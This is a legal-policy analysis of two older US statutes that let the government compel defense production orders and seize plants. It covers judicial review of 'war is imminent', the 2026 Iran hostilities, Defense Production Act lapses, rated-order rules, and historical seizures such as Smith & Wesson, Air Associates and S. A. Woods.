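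*Averette* is probably a company's best precedent, since § 4882 also subjects civilians to compulsion and prison terms. But the narrow reading fits poorly with the statute's coverage of imminent war. The President would have the power while war was imminent, lose it when undeclared fighting broke out, and regain it if Congress declared war. A company could avoid this result by arguing that "imminent" also refers to a declared war. Under that reading, though, the President could not order shells for an army already under fire unless Congress was about to declare war, which is hard to reconcile with a law about supplying armies. The better reading is that serious, sustained fighting between American forces and another country's counts as a time of war under § 4882, though a single raid probably does not.

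### Who decides that war is imminent

The President does not have to proclaim that war is imminent before using the section, and Congress did not specify who decides whether it is. Congress expressly let the head of the department decide whether a plant is convertible and what price is reasonable. A company could argue that by assigning those two decisions but not the one about imminence, Congress left the courts to decide whether war is imminent.

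*Martin v. Mott* (1827) is the main obstacle to that argument. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored a call for militia during the War of 1812, and a court-martial fined him. The law let the President call out the militia when the country was in "imminent danger of invasion", but it too did not specify who judged the danger. Justice Story wrote for the Supreme Court that the decision "belongs exclusively to the President" and binds everyone else. He reasoned that letting soldiers demand proof before obeying would defeat the purpose of the call, and that the proof might be secret. The same reasoning could apply to an urgent order for ammunition.

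The government would also cite the *Prize Cases* (1863). President Lincoln had blockaded Southern ports in April 1861, and the owners of captured ships argued that the blockade was unlawful because Congress had not declared war. The Court ruled against most of them by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that war existed as a fact, which the President could meet "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name", and left him to decide whether the rebellion was serious enough to treat as a war.

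Neither case fits a factory owner exactly. Mott, unlike a manufacturer, owed military obedience. Lincoln was responding to an armed rebellion, and Congress had approved his measures by the time the Court ruled.

In *Lee v. Madigan* (1959), by contrast, the Supreme Court decided for itself whether the country was at peace. The Army had court-martialed John Lee, a prisoner at a military camp in California, for conspiring to commit murder in June 1949. Courts-martial could not try murders committed inside the United States "in time of peace". The government argued that it was still wartime because the United States had not yet formally ended its wars with Germany and Japan, although fighting had stopped in 1945. The Court disagreed, saying that the country could be at war for one purpose and at peace for another, and that judges had to determine what Congress meant in each law. The decision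 supports judicial review of what "war" means in § 4882. It offers less support for reviewing a President's judgment that an attack is coming, since nobody in 1949 was predicting one from Germany or Japan.

Recent litigation over the Alien Enemies Act deals more directly with a President's claim about a foreign threat. The act applies during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Supreme Court ruled in April that detainees had to challenge their removal through habeas petitions in the districts where the government held them, and that the government had to give them enough notice to do so. The law professor Steve Vladeck points to Justice Kavanaugh's statement that all nine justices agreed that judicial review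 was available.

In September 2025, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, found that the proclamation was probably unlawful. The panel accepted the government's facts but held that they did not meet the act's conditions, according to *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025). The majority wrote that encouraging people to enter the country illegally was not the modern equivalent of sending "an armed, organized force". Judge Oldham dissented, objecting that his colleagues were second-guessing the President on foreign affairs, according to *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*, from the public radio station WBHM. A court could review a Title 10 order as the majority did, accepting the President's account of the danger and deciding only whether that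 kind of danger fits the words "war is imminent".

The full Fifth Circuit vacated that ruling by agreeing to rehear the case. At the argument in January 2026, the judges appeared split over how far to defer to the President (Eakin, 2026, *5th Circ. Appears Divided On President's Alien Enemies Power*). By August the government had removed all three named petitioners under ordinary immigration law, so Chief Judge Elrod dismissed the appeal as moot without deciding whether the proclamation was lawful (Elrod, 2026, *W.M.M. v. Trump*). Judge Ho agreed it was moot but would have upheld the proclamation, because in his view judges must defer when a President declares an invasion. Vladeck thinks the government avoided a final ruling because it expected to lose in the Supreme Court, though he accepts that no binding precedent against the proclamation remains.

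A court would probably hear a company's argument that war is not imminent, but it would give great weight to the President's view of the facts. If he says that enemy forces are massing and an attack is days away, a judge is very unlikely to disagree. The company would have a much better chance if the President himself described something other than approaching war, such as industrial espionage or an arms race that might lead to war ten years from now.

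### The 2026 hostilities with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, without a congressional declaration of war. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and Trump announced "major combat operations", according to *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at American allies and blocking shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A two-week ceasefire began on April 8 and became indefinite later that month, but the US Navy meanwhile blockaded Iran.

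On June 17 Trump signed an agreement that eased sanctions while talks on Iran's nuclear program continued, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported. Within two weeks the United States had accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The two sides restored the truce, but it had collapsed again by July 8, according to Turse's *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026). The 60-day memorandum expired on August 17 with no permanent deal in sight, Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) reported. The crisis in the strait was still going on in early December.

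The government's case is easiest for the period from February 28 to April 8. Two countries' armed forces were fighting on a large scale under their governments' orders, which is what Justice Washington meant by public war. During the ceasefire, the government would have relied more on the word "imminent", with the blockade, traditionally an act of war, as further evidence. Whether an order placed in December 2026 qualified would depend on what the forces were doing at the time. Even if the shooting had paused, the repeated failure of ceasefires would make it reasonable to say that war could resume at any moment.

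A company's best reply might be to cite the executive branch's own legal position. Speakers at the think tank Brookings described a test that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel uses to decide whether a President may use force without Congress. As part of that test, the office considers whether the operation's "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" would make it "war in the constitutional sense". A President acting alone therefore has a reason to deny that he is fighting a war. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, wrote that the February attack pushed even the executive branch's generous view of presidential power to its limits.

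If government lawyers told Congress that the fighting was not a war, a company could quote them when the government claimed a wartime power over its factory. The government could answer, citing *Lee v. Madigan*, that the Constitution and § 4882 may use "war" differently. That answer is legally defensible, but the inconsistency might lead a court to defer to the government less.

The trigger was probably met during the fighting, and a judge would be reluctant to rule that it has not been met in the unsettled months since July. The government would still have to show that the goods were "necessary". It could easily defend an order for missile interceptors. An order with no visible connection to Iran would be easier to challenge, although courts seldom question what the military says it needs.

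### The two statutes compared

The table compares § 4882 with the general power in § 3816, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. It leaves out the separate rule for steel.

| | Selective Service section (§ 3816) | Title 10 section (§ 4882) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | President finds prompt delivery to be in the interest of national security, in peace or war | Time of war, or war is imminent |
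| Subject of the order | Articles or materials whose procurement Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, or for the Atomic Energy Commission | Necessary products or materials |
| Recipient | Any person operating a plant, mine or other facility capable of producing the goods | Any person or organized manufacturing industry that produces the goods or could |
| Congressional notice | Above $25 million, written notice and 60 days of continuous session | None |
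| Who sets the price | Company and agency negotiate; if they fail, fair and just compensation, settled later | Head of the department, subject to fair and just compensation |
| Ground for seizure | Refusal or failure over precedence, time, quantity, kind, quality or price | Refusal over precedence, quantity, kind, quality or price |
| Use of the plant | Production of articles or materials the government requires | Manufacture of products needed in war or when war is imminent |
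| Penalty | For willful violations, up to three years in prison, a fine, or both | Up to three years in prison and a fine, with no mention of willfulness |

In peacetime the government can use only the Selective Service section, with its sixty-day wait for orders above $25 million.

In a crisis, the choice of statute depends mostly on the size of the order. The Selective Service section is safer for a modest order of military goods because the company cannot dispute whether war is imminent. For a large order that cannot wait, the government would have to use the Title 10 section and defend in court its claim that war is imminent. It might cite both statutes in a single order, so that if a judge rejected that claim, an order of $25 million or less could remain valid under the Selective Service section.

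In war the Title 10 section is easier to use for almost everything, because it lets the government order a wider range of goods, in any amount, at a price it sets. The Selective Service section would still be useful for taking over a mine, or the plant of a company that accepted an order and then failed to fill it.

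## Use of the two statutes when the Defense Production Act lapses

The two statutes' one remaining practical use is to give agencies a legal basis for priority orders when the DPA is not in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DPA's main powers have lapsed at least twice in the past forty years: from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and in October and November 2025.

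### The Gulf crisis and Executive Order 12742

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, the DPA was due to expire in less than two months. President George H. W. Bush's administration wanted Congress to make the act permanent. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1990), dated September 21, opposed a Senate bill to amend the act and offered to accept a two-year extension instead. Congress passed only short extensions. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-407* (1990) moved the expiry from September 30 to October 5, but Bush did not sign it until October 4, after the act had lapsed. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-411* (1990), which he signed on October 6, extended the act to October 20. Congress did not extend it again until August 1991.

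Meanwhile the armed forces were buying supplies in a hurry. *The Industrial Base at War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that three producers could make three million packaged field meals a month in August 1990, and that twenty-two producers were making sixteen million by the end of the war. Those figures don't separate the effect of priority orders from ordinary purchasing, and many suppliers probably welcomed the business. But an agency that needed a supplier to fill its order ahead of other customers' orders had lost its usual legal means of requiring this.

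On January 8, 1991, about a week before the bombing of Iraq began, Bush signed Executive Order 12742. It relied on the Selective Service section, the two Army and Air Force provisions that Congress later merged into the Title 10 section, and section 82 of Title 50, the First World War statute on ships and war material. The order, which the U.S. Code reprints, divided the power to place mandatory orders among four members of the cabinet:

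- the Secretary of Agriculture, for food
- the Secretary of Energy, for all forms of energy
- the Secretary of Transportation, for civil transportation
- the Secretary of Commerce, for everything else, including construction materials

The officials to whom Bush delegated the placing of orders could pass that power on to other federal officials. His delegation covered everything "except for the taking authority", which is the power to seize plants. If a company refuses an order today, only the President can decide to seize its plant, unless he delegates that power separately.

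Before anyone places an order under the Selective Service section, the Secretary of Defense must determine that prompt delivery for the exclusive use of the armed forces is in the interest of national security. The Secretary of Energy makes the equivalent determination for atomic energy programs. Under the other statutes, the President himself must first make any determination the statute requires. If an official placed a Title 10 order before the President had determined that war was under way or imminent, a company could argue that the official had no authority to place it. The government would point out that Bush also wrote that his executive order creates no rights enforceable against the United States. The company could answer that it was relying on the statute, which gives the power to the President, not the official who signed the order.

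Bush also kept in effect the earlier DPA determinations about which military programs qualified for priority, and directed that the DPA's regulations count, "where appropriate", as regulations under the older statutes. Orders that agencies had "purported" to issue under the DPA would stay in force to the extent that any law supported them. The wording suggests that some agencies had kept placing DPA orders after October 20. If the Secretary of Defense asked another department to place or enforce an order, that department had ten days to act or to refer a disagreement to the President's national security adviser.

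The executive order remains in force but still cites Army and Air Force provisions that Congress repealed in 1993. A company might argue that the President has not delegated the power to place orders under the current Title 10 section. That argument is weak, since Congress re-enacted the same power in nearly the same words, and the President could fix the problem in a day by signing a new order.

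### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department's priorities regulation, 15 C.F.R. Part 700, is the main set of rules for rated orders. A 2003 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations already listed the Selective Service section, the Title 10 section, section 82 and Executive Order 12742 as legal authority for the regulation, alongside the DPA. The version in force in September 2025, in the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, has the same list. (It still calls the Title 10 section § 2538, more than three years after the renumbering.)

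A rated order carries one of two ratings. A DO order takes precedence over unrated work, and a DX order takes precedence over DO orders and unrated work. The order must also name the program it supports, give a specific delivery date, and carry a signature and a standard statement that it is a rated order. The recipient has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order.

The recipient must normally accept. It may not charge more than it charges for comparable unrated orders or impose different terms. If it cannot deliver by the date requested, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet, though a conflict with unrated work is no excuse. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, it may also reject an order if:

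1. the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
2. the company does not supply the item or perform the service;
3. the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
4. the buyer is a private company that makes the item itself; or
5. filling the order would violate another Commerce order or regulation under these laws.

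The second ground gives companies more protection than the seizure statutes do, because both statutes also cover goods that a company could make but never has. An agency that wanted to convert a car factory to tank production would therefore need Commerce to override the regulation, or have to place the order directly under one of the statutes. If a company rejects an order on a ground the regulation allows, the government would have trouble treating the rejection as a refusal that justifies seizure.

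A company can ask Commerce for a hardship exception, and Commerce has 25 working days to respond. The company must comply in the meantime unless Commerce grants interim relief.

### Which rated orders could rest on the older statutes

In *Defense Production Act*, Russell (2025) of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 through 2024. Nearly all supported military goods and services. The Department of Homeland Security placed only about 1,500, almost half of them for disaster recovery. The 2.5 million total is approximate because Defense Department officials estimated the department's share from the number of prime contracts it had awarded.

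The Selective Service section could replace the DPA for only some of the orders, even though so many of them are military.

| Rated order | Could it rest on the Selective Service section? |
|---|---|
| Army order for truck parts for its own use | Yes, with notice to Congress and a sixty-day wait above $25 million |
| Energy Department order for nuclear weapon parts | Yes, with the same limit |
| Navy order for ship repairs | Doubtful, since the section covers "articles or materials" and repair is a service |
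| Contractor's order to its own supplier | Doubtful, since the government is not the buyer |
| Order for weapons for an ally | Probably not, since the goods must be for the US armed forces |
| Order for disaster relief supplies | No |

Other agencies' regulations reflect the same division. For emergency management orders, the eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies* relies on the DPA alone. The Energy Department's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, adds the Selective Service Act's penalties "when applicable".

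The doubt about suppliers matters most in practice. A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. If the Navy orders a navigation system, the priority reaches the maker of its semiconductors without the Navy dealing with that company. Under the Selective Service section, the government places the order with the company that operates the plant, and Congress provided separately for orders between private companies only for steel. Executive Order 12742 lets officials delegate the power to place orders only within the government. The government could argue that the regulation's supplier rules now implement the older statutes as well, but the phrase "where appropriate" could mean that they do so only as far as those statutes allow. It would be safer for the Navy to order the semiconductors itself and supply them to its contractor,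 which is feasible for a few critical parts but not for a supply chain of thousands of companies.

Agencies would also have to change their forms, though one added sentence would be enough. The regulation's standard statement, which reads in part "This is a rated order certified for national defense use", refers the recipient to the regulation but does not mention section 18. A recipient must learn that its order comes under that section, so a company that received the usual form during a lapse could probably refuse the order without risking its plant.

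A company that obeys an order under the older statutes has less protection against claims by its other customers. Section 707 of the DPA shields a company from damages when a DPA order forces it to break another contract, and Haynes Boone notes that this protection does not expire with the rest of the act. But section 707 covers only DPA orders. The regulation offers similar protection for complying with any of its provisions, although a court might question whether any statute lets Commerce cancel private claims when the order does not come from the DPA. A seller of goods could also rely on the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that nearly every state has adopted, which excuses a delay caused by obeying a government order in good faith.

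The Title 10 section would fill more of these gaps in wartime. It could cover weapons for an ally, for example, but probably not services, and the problem with suppliers would remain.

### The 2025 lapse

The DPA's main powers expired again on September 30, 2025, the day before a government shutdown began. Haynes Boone advised contractors that agencies could not issue new rated contracts, or add ratings to unrated ones, until Congress renewed the act. Contracts that already had a rating stayed in force, and agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under them. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, likewise said that agencies could make no new DPA awards. It gave the example of Trilogy Metals, a minerals company in which the government had agreed to buy a 10 percent stake. The company disclosed that the deal would not close until Congress reauthorized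 the DPA.

This advice was right about the DPA but too broad as a statement about all rated orders. Executive Order 12742 and the Selective Service section were both still in force, and the regulation named both as authority. The Army could have placed a new mandatory order for $5 million of truck parts in October 2025 if it told the manufacturer which law it was using. A contractor who relied on the advice to refuse every new order would have taken a serious risk, because the Selective Service section carries heavier penalties than the DPA and also allows seizure.

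The advice was still a fair guide to what would happen for most contractors. It is unclear whether the Defense or Commerce Department relied on the older statutes during the lapse. The Trilogy deal could not have used them, because they let the government order goods but not buy shares. Because of the shutdown, agencies also had little money for new contracts and had sent many of their contracting staff home. At the average rate for 2018 through 2024, agencies would have placed about 40,000 ratings in six weeks, but actual demand was probably much lower.

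That limit would apply in any similar lapse, since an agency needs money to pay for what it orders. When the DPA and the government's funding lapse together, a second legal authority helps mainly with purchases the agency already has funds for.

### The December 2026 deadline

Congress ended the lapse in November 2025 by extending the Defense Production Act to January 30, 2026. The defense authorization act that December extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law then set the current deadline of December 11 (section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the President signed it in early September.

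Government funding under the stopgap also ends on December 11 unless Congress passes full-year appropriations first, so the DPA and the funding could again lapse on the same day. Until then, the Pentagon may not use the funds to begin producing items that had no production funding in fiscal 2026 or earlier. A mandatory order does not lift that restriction, so the Army could have the legal power to order a weapon that is not yet in production but no money to pay for it.

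The annual defense authorization bill is an obvious way to extend the Act again, since Congress used last year's bill to do so. A House text of this year's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, three days before the deadline. If Congress relies on that bill, both houses must pass it and the President must sign it within those three days to avoid a gap. A gap of a few days, like those in October 1990, would do little harm, because existing rated contracts would continue.

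### Whether a narrower DPA would give the older statutes more work

The DPA Modernization Act, the House bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, would also extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. In August 2026 it had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its limits respond to a common complaint that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention. Grabow (2026) makes this argument in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

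The older statutes could not replace the DPA for most of the uses critics object to. They provide no subsidies or loans, and the Selective Service section would not have let President Biden speed up deliveries of baby formula, as he did under the DPA in 2022. But the bill's limits would also apply to routine military orders, which make up nearly all rated orders. For example, an order for transport plane spare parts is usually unrelated to a declared emergency.

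The effect would depend on how closely an order had to relate to an emergency. Dozens of declared national emergencies are in force at any time, most of them supporting economic sanctions, and the President can declare more. Agencies would carry on much as before if courts accepted a loose connection. If courts required a close one, the Pentagon would need another legal basis for ordinary peacetime orders. The Selective Service section could provide it, because that section requires only a finding about national security.

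Narrowing the DPA would therefore probably make the older statutes more important, at least for goods that the armed forces buy directly. This could leave some companies worse off, because the government could then seize their plants for refusing a routine order. Congress could prevent this by writing the same emergency requirement into the Selective Service section, or by exempting routine military orders from the new limits on the DPA.

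## What happened when the government seized plants, 1918 to 1952

Between 1917 and 1950, presidents seized factories, mines, railroads and other businesses about eighty times. Only three of these seizures followed a company's refusal or failure to fill a mandatory order, the situation today's two statutes address. Most of the others arose from labor disputes.

### How many seizures there were, and why

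The best count of earlier seizures comes from a list that Justice Frankfurter attached to his opinion in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer*, the steel seizure case of 1952. The list printed by the U.S. Supreme Court has 81 entries, excluding three from the Civil War.

| Period and type | Seizures | What prompted them | Authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 11 | Factory space for cartridge makers (4), labor trouble (3), unfilled mandatory orders (2), an unperformed contract (1), unknown (1) | Mostly "Constitution and laws", with no statute named |
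| Labor disputes, June 1941 to June 1943 | 8 | Strikes, or an employer's refusal of a labor board's terms | No statute |
| Labor disputes, June 1943 to 1946 | 51 | The same | Section 9 of the 1940 draft act in 42 cases, often with other laws |
| Railroad disputes, 1948 to 1950 | 3 | Strikes, actual or threatened | A 1916 law on transportation in wartime |
| Other seizures, 1941 to 1944 | 8 | Mostly bad management and late or faulty goods | Section 9 in 4 cases |

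One entry on Frankfurter's list covers a single foundry in North Carolina, and another covers half the country's oil refining capacity. Other counts differ partly because entries vary so much in size. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, put the labor seizures of the Second World War at more than four dozen, which fits the 50 on Frankfurter's list up to Japan's surrender. *Internal Military Intervention in the United States* cites a count of 34 defense plants, which probably leaves out railroads, mines and civilian businesses.

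In about fifty of the 62 labor disputes from 1941 onward, workers had stopped work before the government stepped in. In the rest, an employer had usually rejected a labor board's terms, or a union had threatened a railroad strike. Some of the strikes also began because an employer had defied a board.

Section 9 was the forerunner of today's Selective Service section, so 46 of the seizures relied at least partly on an earlier version of that law. None relied on the section Congress enacted in 1948. The count is less certain for section 120 of the National Defense Act, the forerunner of the Title 10 section, because the War Department's seizure orders in the First World War did not name a statute. According to Frankfurter's notes, the department's correspondence shows it was acting under wartime legislation, but several laws allowed seizure at the time.

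### Smith & Wesson, 1918

In August 1918 the National War Labor Board, a federal body that settled disputes in war industries, ruled against the gunmaker Smith & Wesson of Springfield, Massachusetts. The board affirmed the workers' right to join unions and bargain collectively, according to *Workers Allowed to Form Unions* in Utah Digital Newspapers. It also told the company to rehire, with back pay, anyone it had fired in violation of those rights.

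Smith & Wesson refused, telling the Secretary of War that its history had been "singularly free from labor troubles" and calling the board's way of dealing with employees "fantastic", according to *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest* in Utah Digital Newspapers. The Secretary signed a seizure order dated August 31, and the government took possession on September 13.

President Wilson took an equally hard line with workers. When machinists in Bridgeport, Connecticut, went on strike against another of the board's awards, he warned that they would lose their draft exemptions and be barred from employment for a year if they stayed out, according to a news cable in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

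A government corporation, the National Operating Company, ran the Smith & Wesson plant for four and a half months and ended discrimination against union members. The government returned the plant on January 31, 1919, after the fighting in Europe had stopped.

Lawyers later disagreed about whether any statute had allowed this seizure. Attorney General Francis Biddle told Congress in 1944 that none had, so Wilson must have used a power of his own. Frankfurter gave this little weight because Biddle was defending another seizure at the time, and because the officers who took the plant in 1918 had believed they were acting under a statute. The company had objected to the board's labor terms, not to supplying guns.

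### North American Aviation and Air Associates, 1941

The first seizure of the Second World War came six months before the United States entered it. On June 5, 1941, workers went on strike at North American Aviation's aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, which had more than 10,000 employees. On June 9, President Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take over the plant, and the Army sent about 3,500 troops. The strike ended the next day and production resumed. The government returned the plant on July 2, after the company and the union had agreed on a raise and a maintenance-of-membership clause, which requires workers who belong to the union to remain members while the contract lasts.

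Roosevelt's order cited the company's defense contracts and the government's ownership of machinery and unfinished goods in the plant. It did not cite section 9, which had been law for nine months, probably because that section then applied only to an owner who had refused an order, and North American's managers had not refused anything.

The second case was much smaller and went less smoothly. Air Associates made and assembled airplane parts in Bendix, New Jersey. It had about 650 employees there when a union began to organize them, according to FEE, a libertarian foundation sympathetic to the company. *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the official Army history by Fairchild and Grossman (1959), describes how the dispute grew. The United Automobile Workers won an election in June 1941. The company repeatedly challenged the result and would not cooperate with the National Defense Mediation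 Board, the federal panel for such disputes. Strikes delayed deliveries. The Army's air arm threatened to cancel the company's contracts, then found it could not get the parts quickly elsewhere.

After disorder and some damage at the plant, the War Department recommended seizure on October 30, and Roosevelt signed an order within hours. The troops carried machine guns and fixed bayonets, and Time magazine put their number at 2,100, about three for every worker at Bendix. Colonel Roy Jones, who headed the air arm's purchasing in the eastern states, took possession the next morning. He rehired workers "as Americans", regardless of their part in the dispute, according to a caption in Utah Digital Newspapers' *As Army Takes Over Air Plant*. Production soon returned to normal.

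The labor dispute took another two months to settle. The company was short of money and might not have been able to afford the raise the union wanted, so it received advance payments on its Army and Navy contracts and easier terms from its bankers. The Army also pressed the directors to dismiss the company's president, F. Leroy Hill, and its vice president. Time reported that the Army made the dismissals a condition of returning the plant. Hill's successor was willing to meet the union but no more willing than Hill to accept its demands. By December 19 the country was at war, and a senior War Department official wanted the Army out by the end of the month with or without a settlement. The company and the union signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later.

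Within three months Air Associates had fallen behind on production again. It recovered only in April 1942, when the old managers regained control. Replacing them had made a contract possible, but it may also have reduced the output the Army had seized the plant to protect.

### How the Army took over and ran a plant

A seizure normally began with an executive order directing a cabinet member to take possession. If the plant supplied the Army, the Secretary of War received the order and sent an officer to take charge. The orders gave him wide discretion. For example, Roosevelt's order for Air Associates let the Secretary operate the plant through anyone he chose and produce the parts in the company's contracts "or as may be otherwise required", so the War Department could also make goods the company had not agreed to make.

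The officer posted notices saying that the government had taken possession. A photograph in The Cincinnati Enquirer's *Federal Troops Seize Mail Order Plant* shows two soldiers attaching one to a door at Montgomery Ward, the mail-order retailer. When the government took over the coal mines in 1943, it had the American flag flown at every mine. These gestures helped when workers were on strike, because many who would not return to work for the company would return for the government.

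The same managers usually kept running a seized plant. A wartime order from Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let them continue "to the maximum degree possible, consistent with the aims of this order". In most seizures the company cooperated and became the Army's agent, so the officer supervised a business that otherwise ran much as before. The government replaced managers mainly when they were the problem. The Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because it was badly run and behind on its aircraft, and the company had a new board and new officers when the government left a month later. The majority shareholders also put their votes in a trust that favored the new president for two and a half years.

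Most of the officer's difficult decisions concerned labor. According to Fairchild and Grossman, he first had to establish the existing terms of employment, because from 1943 the law required him to keep them unless the labor board changed them. The board wrote its orders in general language and expected the two sides to settle the details. When they would not, the Army had to work out what the order meant for a particular shop.

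Managers tried to use the Army to punish strike leaders, and unions to get rid of unfriendly supervisors. In tense cases the officer in charge therefore required managers to clear any serious discipline with him, usually only for the first few days. For ordinary grievances he followed the plant's own procedure. If that procedure didn't provide for arbitration, the Army took part in the final stage and normally accepted the recommendation of an impartial outsider.

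The government could run a seized plant on its own money or the company's. The choice had legal consequences, since using government money could put the workers on the federal payroll. Army guidance was to leave at the end of a shift if the government was paying for operations and in the middle of one if the company was, presumably because government accounts needed a clear cutoff.

Before the Army left a plant, the officer in charge of labor matters was supposed to settle outstanding grievances, pass on union dues, and get the company and the union to sign a contract if he could. He also met local union leaders to urge them to keep the peace. The Army did not always complete these tasks, and it sometimes left with the original dispute unsettled.

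### S. A. Woods, where the managers would not cooperate

The Army's procedure depended on having someone competent to run the plant. The owners of the S. A. Woods Machine Company in Boston refused to run their plant on the government's terms.

Woods had one plant making shells and shot for the Army and another making woodworking machinery. In 1942 it rejected three union demands: a maintenance-of-membership clause, arbitration of disputes under the contract, and a provision for changing production rates. On August 1, the National War Labor Board, a new body with the same name as the 1918 board, ordered the company to accept all three. The board's orders were not legally binding. Woods said it would not comply, and on August 19 Roosevelt directed the War Department to take its properties.

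The shell plant was in full production, and nobody was on strike. The union had stayed at work because the board had assured it that the government would enforce the order. Robert Patterson, then Acting Secretary of War, argued that no company or union could be allowed to defy the board "with impunity".

The Army could not persuade the managers to settle or to help run the plant. It also could not hope for a change of management like the one at Air Associates, because the president and vice president held a controlling interest in the company. It was unclear whether the Army could carry out the board's order itself. Its lawyers doubted that the government could require federal employees to remain union members, or use federal money for a back-dated raise that the company had promised.

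In late September the Army decided to have another company run the plant. The Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, agreed to operate it as the War Department's agent and to sign a contract with the union on the board's terms. This solved both problems, because Murray knew how to run a machine shop and, as a private employer, could accept the union's clauses.

The arrangement was hard to end. The Army's Ordnance Department could eventually buy its shells elsewhere for less, and it repeatedly proposed canceling the contract. But by then the lumber industry was short of woodworking machinery, which Murray was reluctant to make without the more profitable shell work. The War Department also feared that closing the plant would damage the government's labor policy. It kept ordering shells it no longer needed from Woods until after Germany's surrender, and returned the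 properties at the end of August 1945, three years after taking them.

The Army never used a private operator in this way again, although the Navy had the Todd Shipyard company run a seized shipyard in Los Angeles for the rest of the war. At Montgomery Ward, where the managers were just as hostile, the Army used its own officers and constantly had to enforce its instructions.

The Woods case suggests that an owner cannot defeat a seizure by refusing to help, if the government can find another company able to do the work. It is weaker evidence of how well a substitute performs. The plant was already at full output, so there was no lost production to restore, and Fairchild and Grossman do not compare Murray's output with the owners'. The higher cost of the shells may be a sign that Murray performed worse, but it may have had other causes.

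### The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943

Until the summer of 1943, Roosevelt seized plants in labor disputes without citing a statute. On June 25, during a series of coal strikes, Congress gave him one by passing the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith-Connally Act.

Section 3 of the act expanded section 9 of the draft law in two ways. It widened the kinds of property the President could take from plants equipped for, or easily converted to, making military supplies to any plant, mine or facility that could produce articles useful to the war effort. It also added a new ground for seizure. The President no longer needed a refused order if he found and proclaimed that:

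1. a labor disturbance had interrupted the facility's operation;
2. the interruption would unduly impede the war effort; and
3. seizure was necessary to keep the facility running.

The act also required unions in war industries to give notice of a strike, and the National Labor Relations Board to hold a ballot asking workers whether they wanted to interrupt war production. In the first year unions filed 1,089 notices, but only 232 led to votes and 64 to strikes, according to Time's *Labor Effective Answer*. Some unions used the ballot mainly to get a faster or more favorable decision from a government agency.

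The seizure of Cleveland Graphite Bronze was a typical case under the new ground. In August 1944 the company fired a worker, Elmer Torok, for allegedly breaking a 75-cent lock to get into his locker, and 5,000 employees walked out, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. The War Department took over the plant on September 5, and it reopened the next day. The government gave it back on November 8, after the union agreed to send the firing to arbitration.

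In about a dozen seizures, workers stayed on strike after the government took possession, or walked out again later, and coal miners did both.

The government also began seizing businesses that the armed forces hardly needed. In November 1943 the War Department took over thirteen leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, which were processing leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. A small group of skilled workers had broken away from the main union and struck in defiance of the labor board. When the tanneries reopened, 82 percent of the workforce reported for work. An Army labor official wrote privately that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such"; he thought the purpose was to enforce the rule against wartime strikes. The War Department disliked this role and argued that a civilian agency should take it over, but the White House usually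 overruled the department.

The power to seize strike-bound plants ended on December 31, 1946. The government could keep plants it already held for another six months, and it returned the soft-coal mines on June 30, 1947. Congress considered a general peacetime power to seize strike-bound plants that spring and rejected it. The Senate labor committee preferred that Congress pass a special law if a particular strike became an emergency.

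Because the 1948 act dropped labor disputes as a ground for seizure, neither current statute would authorize the Cleveland and Salem seizures. A strike might still lead to seizure indirectly under the Selective Service section, because a company whose workers are all on strike will probably fail to fill a mandatory order on time. A Senate committee studying labor disputes in 1951 seems to have had something like this in mind. In a passage Frankfurter quoted, it mentioned the President's authority to seize plants under the Selective Service Act. The company would reply that it could not have delivered sooner and that Congress had deliberately dropped strikes as a ground. The government could not rely on the Title 10 section, which requires a refusal.

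### Companies that did not fill an order

The three seizures closest to what today's statutes describe are among the least documented. Two took place on September 23, 1918, when the War Department took over the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company of McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, and the Mosler Safe Company of Hamilton, Ohio. The list gives the reason for both as "failure to fill compulsory order", without specifying whether the companies refused to fill the orders or were unable to. The government kept Federal Enameling for less than three months and Mosler for five.

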